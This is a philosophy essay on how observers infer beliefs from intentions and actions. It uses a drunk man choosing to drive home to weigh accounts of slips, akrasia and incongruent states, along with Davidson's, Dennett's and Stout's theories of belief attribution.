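# Inferring Beliefs from Intentions and Actions, and What Irrational Action Shows

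## From an action to the beliefs behind it

People routinely infer what others believe from what they do. This requires knowing or guessing what a person is trying to achieve, and it works well as long as the person acts sensibly given their own beliefs and goals. But people often act irrationally. When drunk, tired or muddled, they do things that make no sense given what they seem to believe and want, and philosophers of mind and action disagree about what such acts show. Part of this disagreement goes back to Plato, whose Socrates held that nobody who believes a better course is open to them will continue with a worse one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008).

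### The ordinary inference

A woman is running to the station in order to catch the 8.15. Anyone who knows this about her will conclude that she believes the 8.15 has not left. She may be mistaken, since the train may have gone five minutes ago, but that is what she believes. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

- She is doing A (running to the station).
- She is doing A with the intention of achieving E (catching the 8.15).
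- So she believes that doing A will, or may, help her to achieve E.

A means-end belief, like the one in the last line, is a belief that doing one thing will or may help bring about another. We infer her belief about the train from this one, since she could hardly expect running to help if she thought the 8.15 had gone. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, argues for the same order when interpreting animals. An observer may say that an animal calls out because it thinks a predator is near, but only on the basis of a more basic hypothesis, that the animal wants its companions safe and thinks the cry is a means to their safety.

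The inference depends mostly on the premise about intention. Suppose an observer sees only a woman running towards the station. She may want to catch the 8.15 train and believe that it is still there, or she may want exercise and believe that it left long ago. Either combination would explain her running, but the two beliefs contradict each other. One belief can also lead to different acts. In *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, Stout (1991) observes that someone who believes it is raining may take an umbrella, if he wants to stay dry, or run naked into the garden, if he wants a free shower. On Stout's account, a single piece of behaviour by itself justifies only a list of alternative sets of beliefs and desires.

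If nothing constrained which wants an observer could attribute, the observer could defend any attribution of belief by adjusting the want to fit. Bennett imagines someone giving an absurd explanation of an animal's piercing scream, that it wanted to eat an eagle and thought the scream would make the eagle fall dead. He gives two reasons why observers need not accept such explanations. They can check attributions of belief against the animal's surroundings and what it can sense there. They can also rely on basic wants staying fairly constant unless something observable changes them, as a large meal changes hunger, so what the animal pursued yesterday is evidence of what it wants today. People can also state their intentions, as a woman does when she shouts that she has to get the 8.15.

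Once we know a person's intention, inferring the belief behind it seems almost automatic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) even criticizes one family of theories for struggling to explain why a person who does one thing with the intention of doing another must believe the first is a means to the second. The inference becomes difficult when the person seems to believe the opposite.

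### A drunk man gets into his car

A man leaves a party drunk. He intends to get home safely, has said that driving drunk is dangerous, and knows that a taxi is waiting. He gets into his car. By the pattern above, he believes that driving will, or may, help him get home safely, which is hard to reconcile with what he said. At least five things might have happened.

- His belief changed, and by the time he reached the car he no longer thought the drive dangerous.
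- His intention changed, and he now means only to get home, safely or not.
- The belief and the intention both stand, and they clash with what he is doing.
- Both stand, but he never brought them together.
- Habit moved him, as it has after every other party, from the front door to the driver's seat.

Choosing among these requires using the words "desire", "intention" and "belief" carefully. The man may desire several things that he cannot have together, such as being in his own bed within ten minutes, having the car outside his house in the morning, and keeping the taxi fare in his pocket. Such desires don't commit him to anything, but an intention does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention, the philosopher Michael Bratman describes intentions as attitudes that control conduct, that people tend to keep without reconsidering, and from which they reason about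 how to do what they intend. Bratman also thinks it is irrational to have two intentions that one believes one cannot carry out together, but not to have two desires that one believes cannot both be satisfied.

To believe something, by contrast, is to take it to be true, and a belief can be dormant. Stout's example is the belief that grass is green, which a person has all day while doing nothing that depends on it. The man's belief about drunk driving could be dormant in the same way as he looks for his keys. Beliefs also come in degrees, which philosophers express as credences, numbers from 0 to 1. To call drunk driving dangerous is to make a claim about chances, so a man can sincerely think it dangerous and still have a credence of 0.95 that he will arrive unhurt tonight.

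Intentions raise a further difficulty, because "intention" can mean either a plan for later or the purpose behind what someone is doing now. The man may have planned at six o'clock to get home safely, but the observer must infer his beliefs from his purpose in getting into the car at midnight. If that purpose is simply to get home, the observer can conclude only that he believes the car will get him there, and he can believe that while thinking the journey dangerous. So the case is puzzling only if we assume he is still trying to get home safely.

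### States that do not fit together

Beliefs and intentions that belong to one agent at one time and do not fit together are incongruent states. The standard example is a person who intends an end, believes a certain step necessary for it, and does not intend the step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an exact version. A person is instrumentally incoherent who, at some time *t*,

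- intends to do E,
- believes that he will do E only if, at *t*, he intends to do M, and
- does not intend to do M.

The second condition is worded carefully because looser wording would make it apply to people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there need not intend to fly, because she may be going by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth and believes that this will necessarily hurt need not intend the pain, because she will pull the tooth whether or not she intends it to hurt. A new doctoral student who knows that she must one day submit the final paperwork need not intend to do so yet, if she trusts that she will when the time comes. According to the entry, the philosopher Joseph Raz concludes that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare.

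The drunk man, as described, does not clearly meet the definition. He knows that a taxi is waiting and thinks that driving is dangerous, but this does not mean he believes that he will get home safely only if he now intends to take the taxi. He could think that the taxi is the better of two ways home. His states are incongruent in the exact sense only if he has the stronger belief that nothing except the taxi will get him home safely, and his remark about drunk driving is weak evidence for that.

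Beliefs can also be inconsistent with one another, meaning that they cannot all be true. Stout describes someone who believes that he will be abroad for the second half of August, absent-mindedly arranges to meet a friend at home on August 20th, believes that he will keep the appointment, and knows that he cannot do both. Contradictory beliefs are the special case in which a person believes both a claim and its direct denial, for instance that he will be abroad on August 20th and that he will not. Stout accepts that people can have the inconsistent set of beliefs, but finds it absurd to attribute the contradictory pair to anyone. The drunk man would have inconsistent beliefs if he believed that driving drunk is never safe, that he is drunk, and that his drive home will be safe. His beliefs would be contradictory if he believed both that the drive would be safe and that it would not. But the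 original description is of a conflict between a belief and an intention, and whether this resembles a contradiction is disputed.

### Slips, akrasia and muddle

The ordinary inference from action to belief applies when someone does what he intends to do. A slip departs from what the agent intends at that very moment, such as pouring juice into the coffee. Amaya's *The Argument from Slips* defines slips as "actions contrary to a governing intention" and gives the example of a driver who has recently moved house, sets off for home, and finds himself approaching his old address. The driver knows where he lives, has not changed his mind about where to go, and has the skill to get there. He is not under a compulsion either, since noticing the mistake is usually enough to correct it.

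Slips are hard for an observer to recognise because they look like successful intentional actions. The driver turns smoothly into his old street, just as he would if he had come to collect something he left behind. An observer who applies the ordinary pattern would wrongly infer that he was on an errand and believed this was the way to carry it out. If the drunk man's walk to his car was a slip, the inference from his act to a belief about safe driving fails for the same reason.

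Akrasia is intentionally doing one thing while believing that an alternative is open and judging that the alternative would be better, all things considered. This is Donald Davidson's definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weakness of will. The agent need not struggle. In an example the entry takes from J. L. Austin, a diner calmly takes two portions of a pudding that has been divided into one portion each. Akrasia is also distinct from incongruence. A man who judges that taking a taxi is best, but drops his intention to get home safely and drives because he wants the car in the morning, is akratic, yet his remaining intentions and means-end beliefs fit together well.

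Some philosophers doubt that akrasia happens. R. M. Hare held that people's free choices infallibly reveal what they think they ought to do. If someone seems to act against such a judgement, Hare says the person either could not help it or was using "ought" in inverted commas, to report what other people would say. The second explanation has some force here, because some people who say at parties that driving drunk is dangerous are only repeating what people usually say.

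In a muddle, a person fails to connect things they believe or intend, although the beliefs and intentions do not change. The man believes that driving drunk is dangerous and knows that he has been drinking since eight, but at the kerb he does not put the two together. Drunkenness and fatigue are bodily conditions that make several kinds of failure more likely, including muddles, slips and akrasia, so we can know that the man was drunk without knowing which failure occurred.

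In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people who are asleep, mad or drunk have knowledge in a sense and yet do not have it. That would fit the muddled man, who has the relevant belief but cannot use it. But Aristotle also compares the person who lacks self-control to a drunk whose words have no knowledge behind them. If the man had already drunk five glasses when he made his remark about driving, perhaps he never had the belief in any relevant sense.

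Philosophers disagree about how much his words should weigh against his act. According to intellectualism about belief, people whose speech and behaviour conflict believe what they say. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, rejects a leading argument for that position, which is that only states bound up with language and conscious thought are intelligent enough to be beliefs. It is also tempting to credit the man with the belief simply because every sober person has it. Bennett suggests that two-year-olds predict what others will do by combining what they think the other person wants with what they themselves believe, and an adult watching the drunk man can easily do the same.

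### Why the diagnosis matters

The diagnosis determines what an observer should say the man believed when he turned the key. If his belief had changed, he thought the drive was safe enough. If he was muddled or made a slip, he may have thought it was dangerous all along.

It also determines whether he was irrational, and in what way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes someone who wants a gin and tonic, mistakes petrol for gin, and mixes it with the tonic. That person has made a bad mistake, but the intention to mix the drink fits the belief. A man who has come to believe he is fit to drive is in a similar position, though he may well have been unreasonable to form that belief. Amaya holds that a slip reflects badly on neither the agent's judgement nor the strength of his will. Most philosophers agree that someone whose states are incongruent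 in the exact sense violates some requirement of rationality, but they disagree about which one.

What the man does next can also help show which explanation is right. Suppose a friend knocks on the car window and tells him that his taxi is here. If he slipped or was muddled, he will probably get out, perhaps laughing at himself. If he now thinks that he drives perfectly well after a few drinks, the friend will have to persuade him otherwise. If he is akratic, the friend has told him nothing new. If he has stopped caring about safety, the friend will have to give him a reason to care, or take the keys. Bennett's advice for choosing between rival accounts of an animal's mind is to look for further behaviour that fits only one of them, and the man's response to his friend is something like that. The test is imperfect because the friend's words may change the man's mind as well as reveal it.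 If he gets out, he may have remembered what he believed, or may have come to believe it again just then.

Four views of such acts compete. The first, which has roots in Davidson's theory of reasons for action, is that anyone who acts with an intention believes that the act will or may serve it. On this view, a man who drives in order to get home safely must believe at that moment that driving is a way to do so. The second, interpretationism, is that a person has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of him includes, on the assumption that he is largely rational. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) examines Daniel Dennett's version of this view. The third is that one mind can contain states that do not fit together. Some of its defenders add that people keep their beliefs in separate sets, each guiding different behaviour, which is called fragmentation. The fourth is that there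 may be nothing wrong with the man's beliefs and intentions themselves, but they fail to control what he does.

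## The view that acting with an intention requires a means-end belief

The case for this view starts from Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson holds that anyone who does something for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim, towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that what they are doing is an action of that kind. He calls this pair the primary reason for the action. Someone who pulls up weeds because she wants a beautiful lawn favours actions that improve the lawn, and believes that pulling up weeds is one of them.

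The belief connects the act to its purpose. One of Davidson's examples is a traveller who turns left at a fork because he wants to get to Katmandu. If he had no belief that the left fork led there, or might lead there, he could still want to reach Katmandu and turn left, but nothing would make the turn a step towards Katmandu rather than a way of keeping the sun out of his eyes. A stronger desire would not help, because it would give him no more reason to turn left than right until he had some opinion about where the roads go. Davidson adds that to know someone's primary reason is to know an intention with which he acted. If so, he cannot have the intention without the belief.

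A primary reason explains an action under one description and not under others. Davidson imagines flipping a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler, because he didn't know he was doing that. Similarly, the drunk man's driving home, driving home drunk and endangering cyclists may all be one action, and he may have had a reason for it only under the description "driving home".

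The favourable attitude need not be a judgement that the act is worth doing. In another of Davidson's examples, a man has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it a good idea, even when he gives in. So the view allows for akrasia, since a person can do what he judges to be worse, provided he believes it will get him something he wants.

Having the right attitude and belief is not sufficient, because a person can have a reason for doing something but do it for a different reason. Davidson concludes that the primary reason must cause the action. Butterfill shows in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) that even this may not be enough. In his example, Richard favours a subordinate to make her think well of him, and does so because he believes she is very wealthy. But Richard also thinks favouritism does not impress wealthy people. His belief about her wealth causes his action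 without being a reason for it. The view therefore makes a means-end belief necessary for acting with an intention, but leaves open what else is needed.

### How strong the belief must be

There are several candidates for the belief in question. A person who does A with the intention of achieving E might have to believe:

- that doing A will achieve E;
- that doing A will probably achieve E;
- that doing A is likelier to achieve E than anything else she could do;
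- that doing A has some chance of achieving E.

In a later essay, "Intending", Davidson describes a case that counts against requiring a belief that one will succeed. He is pressing hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He has no confidence that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is certainly making the copies intentionally.

The agent also does not have to think that success is probable. Suppose the woman who wants to catch the 8.15 is still some way from the station at 8.16. She thinks that one train in ten leaves late enough for her to catch it, and she runs. Her credence that she will catch the train is 0.1, but she is still running in order to catch it. If we denied this because the odds are poor, we could not explain why she is running.

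She also need not think that she has chosen the means most likely to work. Suppose she thinks that taking a nearby taxi would double her chances of catching the train, but the fare is twelve pounds. She runs instead, to catch the train and save the money. People often choose a less reliable means because it is cheaper or less embarrassing.

The remaining candidate is the belief that there is some chance of success, but it needs a small correction. A man on the platform whistles while he waits. He thinks there is some chance that the train will arrive while he is whistling, but he is not whistling in order to bring it. His credence that the train will come is the same whether he whistles or not, whereas the woman's credence that she will catch the 8.15 is 0.1 if she runs and 0 if she walks. The belief that fits these cases is that doing A may *help* to bring about E. Davidson's 1963 paper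 comes close to this. In its example, the person pulling up weeds favours any action that "does, or has a good chance of," making the lawn beautiful, although the woman at 8.16 has less than a "good chance" of catching her train.

### Intending what one thinks impossible

Some philosophers think that even this belief is unnecessary. In "Impossible Doings" (1992), Kirk Ludwig used examples to argue that people can intend to do what they believe is impossible, and he defended the claim against Fred Adams in "Trying the Impossible" (1995). The cases in this dispute include a soldier who tries to resist torture, a driver who tries to start a car and a rescuer who tries to revive a swimmer, each believing that it cannot be done.

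Suppose the driver is certain that the battery is dead, but his passenger insists that he try, so he turns the key and the engine starts. We would naturally say that he tried to start the car, and his trying seems to have consisted in turning the key with the intention of starting the engine. Ludwig later defended this analysis of trying in general. According to the abstract of his *Let me go and try* (2021) on PhilArchive, to say that someone tried to do a thing is just to say that they did something with the intention of doing it. If that is right, nobody can answer the example by saying that the driver tried to start the car but did not intend to.

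A defender of the means-end belief requirement can reply in two other ways. First, the driver may be less certain than he sounds. People call things impossible when they think them very unlikely, and a credence of 0.001 is reason enough to turn a key, which takes almost no effort. It is also reason enough to keep trying to revive a swimmer, because a life is at stake. Second, the driver may have had another intention. If he turned the key to show his passenger that the car would not start, he believed that turning it would show this.

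These answers cover many real cases. But if we stipulate that the driver wants the car to start and that his credence is exactly 0, the defender must deny that the driver turned the key in order to start it. Adams offers a reason for denying this: if people could try to do what they believe impossible, it is unclear what would make an attempt an attempt at one thing and not another. Ludwig could apparently try to fly across the Atlantic merely by typing the abstract of his paper, which is absurd.

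Ludwig accepts that this needs an answer and thinks he can give one. A plausible answer is that the driver, though certain that this car will not start, believes that turning the key is how one starts a car, while nobody believes that typing is how one crosses the Atlantic. This is also the best reply to Ludwig's examples. It allows that the driver intends the impossible, but only because he still has a belief that links turning the key to starting the engine. The view must then be restated slightly, to require the agent to believe that doing A may help bring about E, or at least that it is what would bring about E if anything could. Davidson is more cautious, saying in "Intending" only that being reasonably sure of failure "perhaps" prevents a person from intending.

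### Three roads and a best bet

Because the belief can be so weak, it is easy to read too much into an act. A traveller reaches a point where the road divides into three, and he is sure that exactly one branch leads to the town. His credence is 0.40 for the coast road, 0.35 for the valley road and 0.25 for the hill road, and he takes the coast road. Does he believe that it leads to the town?

Swinburne (2014), in *Epistemic Justification*, argues that we always believe something as against some alternative. Normally the alternative is its negation, so believing it means thinking it more probable than not. By this standard the traveller believes that the coast road is the wrong road, since he gives a probability of 0.60 to one of the other roads being right. But sometimes the context supplies several alternatives, as when people wonder whether Liverpool, Arsenal or Aston Villa will win the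 FA Cup. Maitzen (1991), in *Swinburne on credal belief*, quotes Swinburne's rule that in such contexts believing something means thinking it more probable than any one of its rivals, though not necessarily than all of them together. By this rule the traveller believes that the coast road leads to the town, because he gives it a probability of 0.40 and the other two roads 0.35 and 0.25.

Maitzen finds this hard to accept. Suppose someone considers five rival claims and gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, leaving a 0.1 chance that all five are false. Swinburne's rule implies that this person believes the first claim, even though he would give himself a 0.7 chance of losing a bet on it. Maitzen thinks we should call this attitude a hunch. The philosopher Richard Gale objects more generally that belief and judgements of probability are less tightly connected than Swinburne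 supposes.

Maitzen seems right about how we use the word "belief", but what the traveller's act shows is close to Swinburne's comparison between rivals. Taking the coast road shows only that he thinks it the best bet, not that he thinks it the right road. If the three roads are otherwise alike to him, he must give the coast road at least as much credence as each of the others. Since the three credences add up to 1, his credence in the coast road must be at least one third. With five roads, the minimum would be one fifth.

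If the roads are not alike, the observer cannot infer even that much. Suppose that reaching the town at the first attempt is worth 100 to the traveller, that the coast road has a toll worth 20, and that the other roads are free. Then taking the coast road is worth 0.40 × 100 − 20 = 20, the valley road 35, and the hill road 25. He will take the valley road even though he thinks the coast road is more likely to lead to the town. Similarly, the fact that the drunk man gets into his car does not show that he thinks driving is safer than taking the taxi. He may think driving is safe enough, given the fare and his wish to have the car in the morning.

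### Whether intending includes expecting to succeed

Cognitivists about intention think we can infer much more about a person's beliefs from his intention. In their view, intending to do something includes, or is, believing that one will do it, and some of them hope this explains why incongruent states are irrational. If they are right, a man who intends to get home safely believes that he *will*.

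The weak version of cognitivism, held by Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman, is that an intention implies such a belief or has it as a part. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, defend the strong version, that the intention is the belief. They take an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a student says "I am going to fail this exam." She is making a prediction if she says it because she has not studied, but announcing an intention if she says it because failing will impress someone she loves. Marušić and Schwenkler argue that she has a belief with the same content in both cases, but that the prediction rests on evidence that she will fail, while the intention rests on her seeing something worthwhile in failing. They draw on David Velleman's distinction between accepting a claim to reflect the truth and accepting it to create the truth.

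They argue that this is the simplest explanation of several ordinary facts. When a friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding, he normally works out the answer by considering the cost and whether he has a duty to attend, rather than by estimating how likely he is to turn up. People usually express an intention by saying what they will do, which is also how they express a belief about the future. They also plan around what they intend, as they do around what they believe. If Petra intends to be in Paris in February, she arranges to meet her friends there.

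Davidson accepts that a person who sincerely says "I will do it" often has to believe that he will. But he thinks this may be because saying it entitles a hearer to count on him, not because he intends to do it. Davidson discusses Grice's example of a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by Tuesday evening. Grice takes such cases to show that, strictly speaking, people intend only what they are sure they will do. Davidson thinks the man spoke accurately, though misleadingly.

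Davidson's main argument is that reasons for intending to do something differ from reasons for believing that one will do it. A sailor sees a squall coming and intends to shorten the mainsail to keep the boat from capsizing. He has reasons to shorten the sail, but they are not in themselves reasons to believe that he will. Marušić and Schwenkler would answer that intentions are the beliefs for which reasons of this kind are appropriate. Davidson rejects a similar reply, that an intention is a belief with an unusual origin. He says that how someone arrived at a belief does not affect what counts as a reason for it.

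The carbon copier is one of several agents who seem to intend something without expecting to do it. Michael Bratman intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but doubts that he will, because he tends to go into autopilot once he is on his bicycle. Alfred Mele describes a basketball player who intends to make a free throw but thinks there is a good chance that he will miss. Marušić and Schwenkler, like Harman and Kieran Setiya before them, reply that intentions can be partial, just as beliefs can. Annie has not quite made up her mind to go to a party and may stay at home watching Netflix, so her intention to go is weak, and so is her belief that she will. Petra intends to fly to Paris on the unspoken condition that the airline is not on strike, and she believes that she will fly there if there is no strike. In both cases the belief matches the intention.

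This reply works better for the strike than for the free throw. According to Marušić and Schwenkler, the player intends to make the shot on condition that he does not shoot it wrongly. The matching belief is that he will make the shot unless he shoots it wrongly, and a hopeless player could believe that as firmly as a professional. In "Intending", Davidson had already complained that conditions such as "if nothing prevents me" leave almost nothing of the original statement. He thinks real conditions give the agent a reason, as when someone intends to leave a party early if the music is too loud.

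So we cannot safely infer from a person's intention that he expects to succeed. But inferring a means-end belief does not depend on cognitivism, which Davidson rejects. The carbon copier does not know whether he will get his ten copies, but he presses hard because he thinks it helps.

### Anger, buses and rats

Some intentional acts seem to involve no means-end belief. In "Arational Actions" (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse discusses people who shout at objects in anger, jump for joy or tear their clothes in grief. Bloom, in *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, lists Hursthouse's three conditions for such an act: the agent does it intentionally, does not do it for a reason, and would not have done it except in the grip of an emotion.

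One reply is to look for a hidden desire and belief. Perhaps a man who kicks a door in anger wants to let his anger out and believes that kicking the door will do it. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (2015) argues that this reply fails, because such pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient for causing emotional actions. Davidson could answer more simply that the man wanted to kick the door and believed that he was kicking it. He allows that people sometimes act "for no reason", meaning for no reason beyond wanting to do the thing. That may save his general account of intentional action, but this belief is not a means-end belief, because the man is not kicking the door as a means to anything.

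Hursthouse's examples therefore do not refute the claim that acting with a *further* intention requires a means-end belief, but they show that an observer has to establish that the person had a further end before asking what he believed about the means. For example, a man who storms out of a party after a quarrel and drives off may have no belief about what the drive will achieve.

Butterfill discusses acts that do have a further purpose. He thinks people do some things because they are aware of reasons for doing them, and do other things intelligently and purposefully without any such awareness. Suppose someone sees the last bus about to leave, feels dismay at the thought of missing it, and starts running. He may have no answer if asked whether he is running to reach the bus before it goes or so that the driver will see him and wait.

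Butterfill supports the distinction with experiments on rats by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. In his simplified description, a rat learns to press a lever that delivers sugar solution. The experimenters then make the rat ill, which gives it an aversion to the solution, and keep it away from the solution until it has recovered. When the rat returns to the lever, it presses as vigorously as a rat that still likes sugar. It stops only after the lever has delivered some solution and the rat has avoided it. If the rat pressed only because it associated the lever with the sugar, its aversion should have made it press less from the start. Butterfill concludes that the rat presses with the purpose of getting sugar, which it still wants because it has not yet discovered its aversion. He also doubts that rats can think about their reasons.

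Neither example shows that the agent lacks a means-end belief. Butterfill says that rats may have beliefs, and he does not deny that beliefs help to cause purposive actions. The man running for the bus has no particular idea of how running will help, but he presumably believes that it may. The examples do count against a more demanding version of the view, which requires the agent to think that the act is justified because it is a means to the end.

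Philosophers also disagree about whether the belief or the purpose is more basic. Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. Those Butterfill calls Mentalists, including Davidson, would say that Sarah's liking lilies is one of Ashwin's reasons because of what he believes about her. Those he calls Teleologists, including Ruth Millikan and Stout, would say that it is one of his reasons because buying lilies normally cheers people up only if they like lilies. A Teleologist can then explain what it is for Ashwin to believe that Sarah likes lilies by pointing to the conditions in which his act would succeed.

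Butterfill argues that Teleologists cannot account for Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving will not impress her. Butterfill thinks that Mentalists have no special problem with Tom. But Tom is an awkward case for anyone who thinks that acting with an intention requires a means-end belief, because he seems to have the intention without the belief. Butterfill insists that Tom is neither in a frenzy nor mistaken about what impresses Ayesha. If he were in a frenzy, he would have no purpose, and if he were mistaken, he would be misguided but not irrational.

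We can describe Tom in a way that meets both requirements and still gives him a means-end belief. He might think that overtaking has a one in fifty chance of impressing Ayesha and that careful driving has a one in three chance, and still overtake in order to impress her. If impressing her is all he cares about, he is irrational by his own standards, because he has chosen the means he thinks is much worse. But suppose Tom is sure that overtaking cannot impress her, and does not even think of it as the kind of thing that impresses people. A defender of the view then has to say either that Tom briefly believed it might, or that he overtook for some other purpose, such as feeling bold.

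### The missing belief or the missing intention

Likewise, either the drunk man believed that driving was, or might be, a way to get home safely, or he did not drive with the intention of getting home safely.

Whether this creates a difficulty depends on what "safely" means. If it means arriving unhurt, there is usually no conflict, since he can think the drive is dangerous and still be fairly confident of doing so. But getting home safely may mean getting home without running a serious risk. A dangerous drive is not safe in that sense even if he arrives unhurt, so if he believes this drive is dangerous, he should not think of it as a way to get home safely.

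The defender can say that the driver lacked the belief that this drive was dangerous, either because he had changed his mind about drunk driving or because he was muddled and never applied his general belief to himself. Or the defender can say that the driver lacked the intention, and was by then driving only to get home. Strictly speaking, the view also allows that he believed the drive was safe and believed it was dangerous, if one person can believe both.

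A critic may complain that nothing could count against the view, because its defenders can redescribe any example by denying that the person has some belief or intention. This complaint has some force if the only evidence for the redescription is that the view requires it. But the redescriptions can lead us to expect different behaviour. A man who thinks he is fit to drive will happily offer a friend a lift, while one who knows the risk but no longer cares about his own safety may refuse to take anyone with him. Davidson also came to think that we have a more general reason to redescribe people who seem to make no sense, because we rely on a standard of rationality whenever we attribute beliefs and intentions to anyone.

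## The view that beliefs are whatever makes behaviour rational

Davidson's reason comes from asking how anyone could understand another person from scratch. An interpreter might hear a man speaking an unknown language and be able to tell only which sentences he accepts as true. Whether he accepts a sentence depends on both its meaning and his beliefs, so she would need to know one to work out the other. In the posthumous essay collection *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) argues that she can only get started by assuming that the man is much like herself.

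This assumption is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the man's beliefs are mostly consistent and, in her own view, mostly true. If he regularly accepts a sentence when the coffee is ready and rejects it when it isn't, she can try interpreting it as "the coffee is ready", but only because she assumes he can usually tell whether it is ready. Davidson thinks that agreement matters more about things in plain view than about hidden things. She can easily accept that the man is wrong about what is in a closed cupboard, but not that he is wrong about most of the cups on the table.

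Davidson thinks interpreters cannot do without charity, because a belief is the belief it is partly because of its connections with other beliefs, with desires and with the world. Someone who thinks that a piece of ice is melting must have many true beliefs about ice, for instance that it is cold and solid and has something to do with water. The fewer of these he has, the less clear it is that he is thinking about ice. Likewise, a belief that it is about to rain must tend to affect what people do if they want to stay dry.

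Davidson makes a similar assumption when he derives credences from preferences, using a method he takes from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. Suppose we know how desirable a farmer finds the truth of a sentence *s*, written des(*s*), and how desirable she finds its falsehood, written des(not-*s*). A logical truth, such as "it will rain tomorrow or it won't", gives her nothing to be glad or sorry about, so we set its desirability at 0. Her credence in *s* is then:

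1 / (1 − des(*s*) / des(not-*s*))

If rain tomorrow is worth 30 to her and a dry day is worth −10, her credence that it will rain is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, the only credence at which the good and bad prospects cancel out. But suppose rain were worth 30 to her and a dry day 10, so that she preferred each to the certainty of getting one or the other. The formula would give −0.5, and since nobody can have a credence below 0, the method could not give her any credence about rain.

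### Dennett's thermostat

Dennett starts from prediction rather than translation. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can work from its physical make-up, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the heat. We can rely on its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the right time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Or we can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever furthers its wants in light of its beliefs. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) had already used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour we can sometimes predict and explain by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

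His basic rule is to attribute to a system belief in all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how it arose, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man in a bar may wrongly believe that there is a snake on a nearby stool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting close to the stool.

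For Dennett, having a belief is just a matter of that belief appearing in the interpretation that best predicts a system's behaviour as a rational agent. Even a thermostat has beliefs on this view, because it is a very simple goal-directed system, one that adjusts its behaviour to bring about some outcome. We can say that it turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough. Dennett does not count a lectern as a believer, though. We could say that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move, but we already knew that without treating it as a rational agent.

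An engineer could say the same of the thermostat, and sufficiently clever Martians could say it of us. If they could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone, it might seem that we have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. When the broker orders 500 shares in General Motors, many other movements and sounds would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. The Martians can see what these have in common only if they think of the broker as wanting and believing things.

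This reply works better for the broker than for the thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that we speak of beliefs and wants only when doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common, which would exclude thermostats. A woman who believes that her train is about to leave may run, hail a taxi or shout at the guard, and little else connects these acts. A thermostat only flips a switch. Dennett accepts that the thermostat has no concept of heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank. If we gave it more ways to sense and change the temperature, it would suit fewer other jobs, and we would have better grounds for saying that its states are about heat. He treats the difference between thermostats and people as one of degree.

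### Stout's reversal

Davidson and Dennett explain what someone does by finding beliefs and desires that would make it rational. Stout thinks this gets the order wrong. When Boris returns a jacket because he cannot afford it, most philosophers would say the real explanation is that he *thinks* he cannot afford it. Stout thinks the fact that he cannot afford it is the more basic explanation, and that we understand beliefs and intentions through explanations of this kind.

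Stout argues that we need a standard of rational behaviour that is independent of the agent's own beliefs and desires. Suppose all we know about two sorts of state, A-states and B-states, is that we attribute them in pairs that fit a person's behaviour. If someone tends to bring about E, we attribute to her a B-state directed at E and an A-state linking her behaviour to E. This would not make her behaviour any more intelligible, because we chose the states to match it. Stout thinks the same would be true of beliefs and desires if our only standard of rational behaviour were whether it fitted them. His independent standard is what it would actually be rational to do, given how things are.

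Stout's account begins with purposive behaviour. Some systems adapt what they do to whatever would be rational in the circumstances. Stout calls the process behind this a teleological mechanism, and thinks that people are essentially things run by one. For example, a woman turning on a light moves her finger until it is on the switch, because that is how to get the light on. We can describe her action this way without mentioning her beliefs or intentions.

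To behave like this, she has to pick up facts. Stout calls this establishing facts. A man who stares gloomily out of the window is establishing that it is raining, even if he does nothing about it. He has changed, because he will not have to look again if he later needs to act on that fact.

Once someone has reached this stage with a claim *p*, he believes it. A man at his desk can therefore have the dormant belief that grass is green, since he could act on it without checking. He does not believe that there is a single dandelion in the middle of his lawn, even if there is one, because he would have to look first. Similarly, a chess player who would find a queen sacrifice after several minutes' thought does not yet believe that she should sacrifice her queen.

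False beliefs arise when the mechanism goes wrong. Stout imagines misremembering how to wire a plug and attaching the blue wire to the live terminal. This is not the rational thing to do, but it is what would be rational if blue went to live, and the rest of his behaviour still adapts to the facts. He finds the real terminal and the real blue wire, and his hand moves accordingly. Stout says that a "partial" mechanism is at work, which takes one thing as settled and otherwise responds to the world. Intentions work in the same way, except that what the agent takes as settled is that something is worth achieving. Leaving out some refinements, his definitions are:

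- An agent believes *p* if, in situations where it does no more perceiving or reasoning about *p*, it does what would be rational were *p* true.
- An agent intends E if, in situations where it does no more perceiving or reasoning about whether to achieve E, it does what would be rational were E the rational thing to achieve.

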